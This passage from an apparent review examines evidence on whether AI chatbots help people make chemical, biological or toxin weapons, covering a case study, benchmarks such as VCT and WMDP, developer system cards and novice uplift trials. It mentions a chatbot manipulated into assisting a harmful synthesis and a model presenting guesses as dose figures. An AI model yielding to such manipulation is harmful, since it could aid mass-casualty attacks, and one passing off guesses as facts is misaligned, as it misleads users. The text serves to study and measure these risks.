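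The case study illustrates how someone might manipulate an AI system into helping with the synthesis of a harmful substance. It is the part of the paper closest to direct evidence, but it cannot measure uplift because it includes at most one attempt with the model and none without it. If one person tries once and succeeds, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The demonstration also cannot show how often people with the same training would succeed without the model. If they would succeed 80% of the time using textbooks and a search engine, the model can add at most 20 percentage points, but if they would never succeed without it, it could add up to 100.

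A demonstration by a team that includes toxicologists may also reveal little about what a novice could do. Researchers tend to publish the attempt that worked, so readers need to know how many attempts it took.

One verified counterexample is still enough to disprove a developer's claim that its model never assists with a certain kind of request, but only for that version of the model. Much more capable chatbots have since replaced those available in 2023, so the case study is now evidence about safeguards that no longer exist in the same form.

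Rubinic and colleagues proposed three kinds of remedy: technical measures, particularly explainable AI; ethical guidelines written jointly by several professions; and policy changes leading to comprehensive regulation. Explainable AI shows how a system arrived at its output, which helps a doctor decide whether to trust a recommended dose. It is a less obvious defence against misuse, because someone can use a dangerous answer without knowing how the model produced it. It might help indirectly if developers used it to check whether a model recognises a hazardous request. Rubinic and colleagues also point out that AI could help develop countermeasures against new hazardous substances, a benefit that broad restrictions on toxicology might put at risk.

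### The replies

Watari and Tokuda replied in the same journal in December 2023, three months before the original article appeared in print. They agreed that AI needs an ethical approach and argued that clinical professionals need more education in ethics. They cited a survey of medical graduates in Japan, only a small percentage of whom had been taught about the war crimes of Unit 731. They also wanted professional schools to teach the ethical use of AI.

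The letter points out, as technical proposals tend not to, that doctors and scientists have themselves built biological weapons. Professional training therefore does not guarantee good intentions, and a system that gives verified clinicians fuller answers would rely partly on their ethics. However, the survey measured whether graduates had been taught a piece of history, not whether such teaching changes anyone's behaviour, and ethics classes in medical schools would not reach members of the public who use chatbots. Education may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as helping clinicians recognise a suspicious request from a colleague, but the letter provides no evidence about how much LLMs help with weapons.

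In 2024 the journal returned to the subject with *Spotlight commentary*, in which Petković, Strika and colleagues surveyed the uses of AI in clinical pharmacology, from drug discovery to clinical trial design, and gave one paragraph to bioweapons and toxins. They cited Rubinic and colleagues on the danger and Watari and Tokuda on the importance of education. They recommended ethical standards that require transparency, accountability and secure access, and laws that carry strict penalties and help countries cooperate. They did not explain what secure access would mean for a doctor with an urgent question about an overdose.

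Robert Likić, one of the commentary's four authors, also co-wrote the 2023 review. This is not improper, but it means the commentary was not an independent assessment. The commentary also contained no new data. By the end of 2024 the journal had published three items that discussed the danger of bioweapons, but the original case study was the only demonstration among them. A scoping review that counted papers would record three, and a later article that cited all three as support would raise the count to four without adding to the evidence available in September 2023.

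Elsewhere in the commentary, Petković and colleagues distinguish generating hypotheses, where they consider AI clearly useful, from testing them, which requires careful attention to data quality and validation. This distinction would also have been useful in their paragraph on weapons. The 2023 case study raised the hypothesis that chatbots might help people make harmful substances, and neither reply tested whether they do.

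### What a search of journals misses

Publication takes time, and AI models change quickly. Zhang and colleagues needed the equivalent of one and a half full-time researchers for a year just to screen papers, and their review appeared more than 16 months after the search. When they repeated the search, the literature on AI in pharmacy practice had doubled within a year. Adding the new papers would have taken roughly as much work again, and more papers would have appeared in the meantime.

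The studies in a review are even older than the review itself. Al-Arkee and colleagues published their review in 2026, but at least six of its 14 studies had tested ChatGPT-3.5, the version launched in 2022. This delay makes the results too pessimistic about how often models give correct drug information, but it would make results about misuse too reassuring, because an old model's failure to complete a hazardous task is poor evidence about a new model that answers more accurately.

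Much of the relevant testing never appears in a journal. AI companies test their models for dangerous knowledge before release, and any results they publish appear in their own reports. Searching PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science would miss most of these. Al-Arkee and colleagues excluded letters, commentaries, news and institutional reports to keep their standards consistent. That rule suits a review of clinical accuracy, but in a review of bioweapon risk it would exclude company and government tests along with opinion pieces.

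Widening the search brings in weaker material, though. *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (OECD, 2026), an entry in the OECD.ai incident monitor, reports that experts hired by AI companies to test their chatbots documented several cases in which major chatbots gave detailed instructions concerning biological weapons. An AI system wrote this summary from a news article, and a notice on the page says not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The summary describes no comparison with other sources of information, and it concerns biology rather than drugs or poisons. Reviewers should use such an entry to trace the original tests rather than count it as a study.

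Secrecy also distorts the published evidence. Researchers who discover that a model gives real help with a weapon have good reason to withhold the details, and sometimes the whole finding. Reassuring results are safe to publish but less interesting to journals and journalists. Suppose evaluators run 20 tests, of which 5 find serious help and 15 find none, so the true share of worrying results is 25%. If they keep 4 of the worrying results secret and publish everything else, the share in the literature is 1 in 16, or 6%. If they publish all 5 worrying results but only 5 of the reassuring ones, it is 50%. A reviewer who sees only the published tests doesn't know which results are missing, and so can't tell whether the published share is too high or too low.

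The lack of quality grading makes these problems worse. A letter, a one-off demonstration and a trial with hundreds of participants each count as one record in a scoping review unless the reviewers separate them. When a literature consists mostly of opinion, as the early writing on chatbots and bioweapons did, counting records can make a widespread worry look well supported by evidence.

### What a better protocol would include

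A new review should first separate chemical agents, toxins and infectious agents into categories. Its protocol should also distinguish general chatbots from specialised biological design software, and help with planning from help with practical work. An empty category would then show a gap in the research, for example that no one had run a controlled trial on toxins.

The search should cover preprints, computer-science conferences, company safety reports and publications by government testing bodies as well as medical databases. Tricco and colleagues' checklist has a companion for reporting searches, PRISMA-S, which would help readers repeat such a search. Another companion, PRISMA-LSR, covers living systematic reviews, which teams update as new studies appear. Regular updates would reduce the delay, but the experience of Zhang and colleagues suggests that a small team could keep up only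 if the question were narrow or software did the first screening. If that software were an LLM, people would need to check a random sample of the papers it rejected.

The form for charting each study would do most of the work of separating evidence from worry. For every test it should record:

- the model, its version and the date of the test
- whether the usual safeguards were switched on
- the participants' training and the resources available to them
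- whether there was a comparison group, and what it could use
- what the researchers measured: written answers, plans or completed practical work
- who paid for the study, and whether the authors withheld any results

Reviewers should then do the critical appraisal that is optional under PRISMA-ScR, and report opinions, demonstrations and controlled comparisons separately. They should also count underlying studies instead of publications. Under that rule, the three items in the *British Journal of Clinical Pharmacology* would appear as one demonstration and two responses to it.

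To find unpublished results, reviewers could start with Arksey and O'Malley's consultation stage and ask companies and government evaluators, in confidence, how many tests they had run in each category and how many had produced worrying results. Even without further details, those totals would show how much of the evidence is unpublished. Companies might refuse or answer selectively, so the review should name the organisations it approached and state which ones replied. An independent register in which evaluators listed each test before running it would be more reliable, because readers could see which results were missing.

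The review could also become hazardous, because gathering scattered reports of what models can do and noting which safeguards failed produces a guide for people looking for the weakest system. Before the search begins, the protocol should therefore specify who may see the sensitive records, how to store them and what the public version will leave out. Most readers would need only the category of substance, the kind of help the model gave and the strength of the evidence. The exact questions and answers could go privately to the developers able to fix the problem.

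## Testing what models know with expert questions

Evaluators test a model's knowledge with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that let them compare it with earlier models, competing models and human experts. Benchmarks cost much less than trials with human participants, so developers rely on them heavily when judging whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

### How a benchmark works

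A team first lists the knowledge a task requires. Specialists write questions about it, and other specialists check the answers and discard questions that are ambiguous, too easy or too dangerous to publish. The team then gives the questions to models and, ideally, to human experts. Graders mark multiple-choice answers against a key and written answers against a rubric, which lists the points a good answer must include and the errors it must avoid.

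The format has a large effect on the score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model knows the answers to 40. If each question has four options and the model guesses the other 60, it will get about 15 of them right by luck and score 55%. A correction for chance recovers the true figure:

share known = (score − chance score) ÷ (1 − chance score)

If a model scores 55% on questions with four options, correcting for guessing gives (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 40%. On harder benchmarks, the model must select every correct statement from a list and gets no credit for a partly correct selection. Five statements allow 31 possible selections, so guessing would add only about two percentage points, and the same model would score about 42%.

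Refusals can hide knowledge. Suppose the model knows the answers to 40 of the 100 questions but refuses 20 because they look hazardous, including 15 it could have answered. Ignoring lucky guesses, its score falls from 40% to 25%. Leaving out the refused questions gives 25 ÷ 80, or 31%, which is still too low. If the model had known none of the 20 refused answers, leaving those questions out would give 40 ÷ 80, or 50%, which is too high.

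When the biosecurity research group SecureBio gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 its test about dangerous human pathogens in April 2026, the only models with higher scores had refused many of the questions. One of them, Claude Opus 4, had refused more than 90%. To avoid such refusals, developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the usual safeguards.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes models that copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring software treat correct answers as missing until the team fixed the problem. Reflection AI also counts refusals as wrong answers on three of its four biology knowledge tests and doesn't report them separately, so a low score on those tests could reflect either a lack of knowledge or refusals to answer.

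### The Virology Capabilities Test

Developers have made particular use of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures whether a model can identify what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. SecureBio excluded material it considered too hazardous, so the test covers only standard, everyday research methods.

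SecureBio then gave virologists questions matched to their own specialities. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in science, reports that they averaged 22.1% even with internet access. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

VCT questions list between four and ten statements and require test-takers to select exactly the correct ones, so the low expert average is consistent with virologists judging most statements correctly. If errors were independent, a virologist who judged each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would get all five right on about 22% of questions (0.74⁵).

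The answer key also records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that models are surprisingly good at identifying expert consensus, probably because they are trained on writing from the whole field, while each expert knows only part of it. A model may also lose marks because the key is wrong, and SecureBio has found several cases where models consistently give answers that differ from the key. This problem will grow as models surpass the people who write the questions.

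Scores have continued to rise since 2025:

| Who answered | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own speciality | 2025 | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

The GPT-5.6 figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and the Claude figure from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). All these models score far above the expert average, but the differences between the newest ones mean little. With 322 questions, a score near 55% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, treating the questions as a sample of those the team could have chosen. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

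Changing the answer format can hide progress altogether. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an early version of VCT that asked for a single correct answer. Both scored 59%, but in SecureBio's harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

Open-weight models, which developers cannot control after release, have also outscored the experts. Reflection AI tested 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a 2026 revision of VCT, on which experts scored 21.1%. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%.

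### Grading written answers by computer

Multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model can write usable instructions, and paying experts to read long answers is slow and expensive. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's attempt to automate the grading. The researchers tested models' biological knowledge and asked the models to write protocols for common laboratory techniques that could also help someone create a stand-in for a biological threat. An automated grader then scored 11 models against the team's rubrics. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best, though both are now long out of date.

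Preliminary checks suggested that the grader had reached "parity" with human experts, but Persaud and colleagues say that firm conclusions need a more rigorous study. RAND's summary gives no rate of agreement, and a raw rate could mislead. If the grader and an expert each passed 90% of answers, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 90% agreement would give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.44.

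A grader that matched the experts perfectly would still reproduce any faults in their rubric. Persaud and colleagues name the order of steps as one difficulty, and a procedure with the right steps in the wrong order may fail. Anthropic plans to drop an automated DNA-design test partly because its scoring can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work. Reflection AI has three language models grade each written answer and uses the majority verdict, which limits the effect of one model's mistakes but not of mistakes that all three share.

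### Chemistry, toxicology and pharmacology

VCT is only weak evidence of what models know about medicines and poisons. It shows that models can learn practical virology knowledge that specialists regarded as tacit. The same may be true in chemistry, but a virology score cannot confirm it.

The main chemistry test is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public benchmark of 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The chemistry questions follow the stages of an attack, from obtaining materials to using the weapon. To avoid publishing instructions for an attack, the question writers asked about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and two more looked for sensitive content in the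 biology and chemistry parts.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. To check that the public questions were a fair proxy, they tested two models on 122 questions they had considered too sensitive to publish. The models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, but all 122 concerned biology. The chemistry part also covers explosives, so its score doesn't measure knowledge of toxicology alone. Newer models may have been trained on the public questions.

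Several newer benchmarks cover chemical hazards. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) combines WMDP with parts of three other benchmarks. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 samples. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) adds a set of questions about images of chemical structures.

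| Set | What it tests | Knowledge or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry part | 408 questions on the stages of a chemical or explosive attack | Knowledge |
| ChemBench, toxicity and safety part | Toxicity and chemical safety | Knowledge |
| SciKnowEval, toxicity part | Predicting whether a molecule is toxic | Knowledge |
| SOSBench, chemistry part | Responses to hazardous chemistry requests | Behaviour |
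| ChemSafetyBench | Responsible handling of hazardous chemical knowledge | Mainly behaviour |
| Amazon's image set | Recognising chemicals, assessing hazards and judging responses | Both |

These scores cannot be added together. A model that knows a lot about toxic chemicals but refuses to discuss them could do well on both kinds of test, and so could a model that is useful for drug safety. Predicting toxicity helps chemists reject dangerous drug candidates early, but it could also help someone look for a more toxic molecule.

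None of these question sets tests weapons-relevant pharmacology. WMDP covers the making and use of chemical weapons, the toxicity sets cover general chemical hazards, and pharmacists' examinations cover medicines but not their deliberate misuse. Private tests may not cover it either. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes WMDP's chemistry questions among its public tests of knowledge, but its four private knowledge tests all concern biology.

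A pharmacology benchmark would be hard to design because a useful medical model could almost never get a low score, which is the most informative result on WMDP. Models already pass pharmacist licensing examinations, and a test of facts about overdoses and interactions would flag every model good enough for a hospital. To distinguish dangerous knowledge from ordinary competence, a benchmark would need to concentrate on knowledge that clinicians do not use, such as production and delivery, and compare models with both toxicologists and standard drug references.

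### What developers report

Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. A model reaches the lower of the card's two thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, though it says it is hard to be fully confident of this, and judges that the model has not reached the higher one.

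All the automated tests behind that judgement were biological. The chemical evidence came from experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated its assistance from 0 to 4. Two chemists rated it 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. The two higher chemistry ratings are a good reason to test chemistry more thoroughly, but there were too few raters to establish how capable the model is.

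Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model presented guesses as dose figures, a fault clinical pharmacologists would recognise. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others included them in their plans.

In the system card, a VCT score counts as notable if it reaches the experts' score of 22.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed that score in 2024, so the threshold no longer distinguishes new models from one another.

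OpenAI rates biology and chemistry together, so its ratings do not show whether the concern is about biology, chemistry or both. In August 2026 it treated new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as "High" capability in this combined category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September, and the technology site Notebookcheck reports that GPT-6 Astra is also rated High, one level below "Critical". The outside evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol concerns biology. SecureBio found that the model outscored every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests.

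Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in June 2025, compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found the model ahead of experts on three tests and roughly level on three others. The model had an advantage on VCT because it took the easier single-answer version, while the experts took the harder one. By April 2026, however, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had outscored every expert on VCT in SecureBio's tests.

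Reflection AI rates its open-weight model, Beam, as "Limited" for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. This rating means that the model adds no material risk beyond comparable open-weight models. Beam scored 61% on SecureBio's dangerous-pathogen test, the highest of 13 models and about twice the expert reference of 31%. Because the rating is relative, it can stay the same while the whole group becomes more capable, so it is a poor measure of total risk.

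### What the reports leave out

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 things a reader needs to know about a chemical or biological benchmark. They cover why the test matters, how the team built and graded it, how the team ran the model, the model's results, the comparison with humans, and how the developer interpreted the results.

Reed and colleagues, who helped write the standard, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, but no Gemini test even partially met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and no Claude test met more than 11 of 23.

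None of the three reports gave a sample question with an answer, a full account of how the testers got the model's best performance, or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The last omission is particularly serious because it lets a company explain away any result. Without sample questions, some scores are also almost impossible to interpret. Anthropic's Claude 4 report, for example, included a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions tested isolated facts or the ability to plan.

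Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, since a sample question can be hazardous and a published one can leak into training data. STREAM recommends giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which can vouch for them publicly. Reporting has also improved in places. In its 2026 card, Anthropic states which version of the model took each group of tests and what VCT score it considers notable.

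STREAM assesses how clearly a developer describes the benchmarks it ran, but not whether it chose the right ones. This matters for pharmacology because a report could do very well on the standard with excellent descriptions of virology tests and no chemistry test.

### Why knowledge is not successful use

A benchmark question already describes the problem clearly, includes the relevant details and has an answer that experts agree on. Someone working alone first has to notice that something has gone wrong and decide which details to mention. SecureBio accepts that asking VCT-style questions takes considerable expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can help a beginner learn to ask them.

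Benchmarks also don't compare models with the internet, and uplift is defined by that comparison. For this reason, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls for studies of real people as well. In the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues, even mostly expert-level chemical instruction produced no material uplift.

Benchmark scores can also understate how much a model can help. Each time Reflection AI asks the model a knowledge question, it allows one reply and no tools, whereas a real user can search the web, ask follow-up questions and tell the model what happened after each attempt. A person could therefore get more or less help than a score suggests.

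Evaluators could once use a model's low score on expert questions to rule out serious help with bioweapons. The best models now outscore specialists in biology, so knowledge tests can seldom rule this out. Giving novices the same questions with and without a model comes closer to measuring how much the model helps, though it still tests answers rather than practical work.

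## Trials of novices on planning and computer-based problems

An uplift trial resembles a clinical trial of a new drug, with access to a model in place of the treatment. Letting participants build a weapon would be unsafe, so researchers often ask them to write plans or solve problems at a computer. Testing practical skill requires hands-on work, as in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which had 153 participants with little laboratory experience.

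### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide who counts as a novice, because complete beginners may not understand a model's answers and specialists may not need them. In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of training for most types of weapon. Members of the chemical group had to have passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, such as toxicology, but could not have a chemistry degree.

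The researchers then assign people to groups at random, so that the groups are likely to be similar in everything except access to the model. If participants chose their own groups, those who chose the model might be more experienced or motivated, and would have done better anyway.

The comparison group needs whatever a real person would have without the model, usually an ordinary search engine. This has become harder to arrange because search engines now show answers written by AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, told their comparison group to use a search setting that leaves those answers out. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who reviewed AI in pharmacy.)

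Specialists grade the work without knowing who used a model. This blinding is imperfect, because people with a model tend to write differently. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the responses of participants with a model averaged about 38 words longer than the others' and contained more step-by-step lists, which an experienced grader might notice.

Before seeing results, the researchers should also state how large an improvement would count as dangerous. Otherwise a developer can dismiss an unwelcome result as too small to matter.

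The number of participants determines what a trial can detect. A common approximation for the number needed in each group is:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ is the rate with it. The formula gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 people per group. With ten per group, a trial could reliably detect only a very large rise, roughly from 20% to 75%. Several developers' trials have been about that size, so a finding of "no significant difference" from one of them is weak reassurance.

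### Differences, ratios and odds

In the same symbols, the two main measures of uplift are:

uplift as a difference = p₁ − p₀

uplift as a ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

The two can give opposite impressions, as these invented results show.

| Task | Success without model | Success with model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5.0 |
| Moderate | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 |
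| Easy | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 1.5 |

The very hard task has the largest ratio and the smallest difference because its baseline is so low. A low baseline also makes the ratio unstable. If one more person in a comparison group of 100 had succeeded, the baseline would have risen from 2% to 3% and the ratio would have fallen from 5 to 3.3.

A high baseline has the opposite effect. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio on the easy task could never exceed 1.7. Readers need both raw rates to interpret either measure.

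Some papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25 and a 50% chance means odds of 1. On the moderate task, the odds ratio is 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4, although the success rate rose only 2.5-fold.

### Early trials of attack planning

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, 2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest tested two models available in summer 2023. Fifteen teams role-played as attackers and wrote plans. The main comparison involved 12 of them, spread over four scenarios. In each scenario, one three-person team had only the internet, and two others also had a model. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

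Four specialists in biology and four in security scored each plan from 1 to 9 on whether it could work. The researchers combined the biology and security scores with a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. An attack fails if either half fails, so a plan that scores 8 for security and 2 for biology gets 4 instead of the ordinary average of 5.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that about 64% of such studies would show a gap at least this large if the models made no difference. No plan reached the level the researchers called satisfactory.

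Although the study was small, its published scores imply a 95% interval for the effect of using a model that runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A large average benefit was therefore unlikely for these teams and these models. But the teams consisted of researchers, most of whom had relevant experience, and one of the models refused many of their detailed questions. The result is also dated, and it does not show how novices would perform using a model without safeguards.

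Two additional teams knew little about either biology or language models. They had a model but produced the worst and third-worst plans of the 15. No comparable team worked without one, so their scores can't show whether the model helped. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than whether it had a model.

Anthropic reported a different result in 2025, in the system card for its Claude 4 models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

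| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Still, a rise of 38 points is large, and the ratio for Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 was only 1.53 on the same rubric.

Under thresholds Anthropic had set, a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and one of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Because the internet-only group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4, so this trial could never have reached the upper threshold. The result for Opus 4 fell below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out serious help and, as a precaution, released the model with stronger safeguards.

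The ratio was also uncertain, since Anthropic gives the internet-only average as 25% plus or minus 13 points. With the same score for Opus 4, the ratio would be 5.3 if the true average were 12% and 1.7 if it were 38%.

In a later article, Anthropic attributed the contrast with RAND's result to better models. Better models probably explain part of it, because the ratio rose with each stronger model in Anthropic's trials. But Anthropic also removed the safeguards, recruited different kinds of people and used a different scoring system, any of which could have widened the gap.

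The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. Anthropic has since run two more for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. According to *Section 2*, an outsider's notes on the system card, average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview users still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for users of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

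### Biology problems at a computer

Attack plans are hard to grade because nobody can test them by carrying them out, so Zhang and colleagues used problems with known answers. They recruited ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology to answer written questions, and 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience to do longer coding tasks. The eight task sets included the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task and could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded.

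Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The headline result describes this odds ratio as 4.16 times the accuracy, but after statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models. That is roughly three and a half times as high, a gain of about 12 percentage points.

Results on two of the tests show why the choice of measure matters:

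| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Difference | Ratio | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 | 31.0% |

The VCT showed a larger ratio between the groups than the pathogen test, but a smaller difference. The 5% VCT score of participants without models is barely better than guessing. The comparison used 60 questions, with about two participants answering each. If half of those answers came from people without models, they got about three right, and one more correct answer would have lowered the ratio from 5.4 to about 4.

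Novices using models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. On the fourth, a test of basic molecular biology methods, experts scored 32.5% and novices 25.3%. However, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on these tests. The results therefore show that novices with a model and more time can outscore experts, but not that they are as capable as experts.

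The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the people using them. This may be partly because participants distrusted good answers. About 83% tried to check the models' answers, half were unsure how to interpret differences between models, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. Such deference would be dangerous in a hospital. When pharmacists in Singapore reviewed prescriptions with a model, their accuracy on dosing errors fell, probably because they trusted it too much.

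Assisted novices outscored the best model alone on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. They scored 27.8% and the model scored 21.1%. However, some participants had found questions from the test posted online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped using it early.

The study has other weaknesses. Only the 47 people doing coding tasks were randomly assigned. The ten who answered written questions alternated between working with and without models, which balances out differences between people but let them predict whether they would have a model next. They also knew when they had a model and earned the same hourly pay however well they did, so some may have given up sooner without one. Claude Opus 4 was added to the available models when it came out halfway through, so the trial measured a changing set of models rather than one product. Only 11% of participants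 used Opus 4, and it made no significant difference to the results.

None of this is likely to account fully for gains of 20 or 30 points. Their exact size is less certain, and most of the written answers came from the same ten people.

The claim about safeguards is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty overcoming safeguards. They got this figure by having a language model look for complaints in participants' written comments, and someone who never triggered a refusal would have had nothing to complain about. The same method recorded model refusals for 22% of people in the comparison condition, even though they had no model.

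Models failed to help novices on only one task set, and this may be the most useful result for medicine. On a long virology design task, novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. A grading problem also makes these scores less reliable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models did not help because every participant had been given the key research paper. This explanation is plausible, because if models help mainly by finding the right source, they will add little for someone who already has it.

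### Creating a plan and revising one

Writing a plan from scratch and fixing an existing one are different skills, so Gupta and colleagues measured a model's help with each separately. One group planned with Amazon's unreleased model from the start, and another used only a search engine. A third planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the same plans with the model on the second.

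To measure how much the model helped with writing a plan, the researchers compared plans written with it against all the first-day plans written without it. To measure how much it helped with revising, they compared each second-day plan with its first draft. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the second-day improvement may reflect extra time.

At least two technical specialists and two specialists in security or terrorism scored every plan. The technical specialists judged whether each stage was accurate, complete and likely to succeed, and the others judged whether the attacker could carry it out without being caught. An extra specialist joined when scores differed widely.

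In the study, an improvement counted as material uplift only if it was both statistically significant and large, in new plans as well as revised ones. With so many scores to compare, a few would look significant by luck. Gupta and colleagues guarded against this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, for example, each would have to meet a level of 0.25% instead of 5%. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss.

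| Weapon type | Search engine, then model | Search engine only | Model from the start | Instruction rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | 26% | No |

The participant counts in the middle columns add up to 531, four more than the total of 527 that the paper gives elsewhere.

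Specialists rated the model's chemical and radiological instruction almost equally highly, but only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the threshold. The chemical plans came close only in their non-scientific parts, and their scientific quality did not improve.

Gupta and colleagues also asked how likely the model-assisted plans were to succeed, and compared the answers with the success rate of past attempts. For chemical plans, the most cautious average estimate was 11% both for delivering the weapon and for causing mass casualties, which exceeded the historical benchmark for casualties but not the one for delivery. The corresponding estimates for radiological plans were 23% for delivery and 21% for mass casualties, and both exceeded their benchmarks. Biological and nuclear plans fell below the benchmarks on every applicable estimate.

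Only radiological uplift was confirmed, because only it passed every part of the test. The technical quality of new plans improved significantly, and the improvement held up when people revised old plans. The trial does not establish why the model helped more in this field. Gupta and colleagues suggest only that a model's abilities interact with the kind of knowledge each field requires. Group size does not explain the difference, since the radiological group had the fewest people using the model from the start.

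Because both kinds of improvement are required, a model that was excellent at repairing flawed plans but no better than a search engine at starting new ones would count as providing no material uplift. Someone with partial training is most likely to have a flawed plan to repair. In at least one field, the two measures moved significantly in opposite directions, so a combined verdict can hide a real effect.

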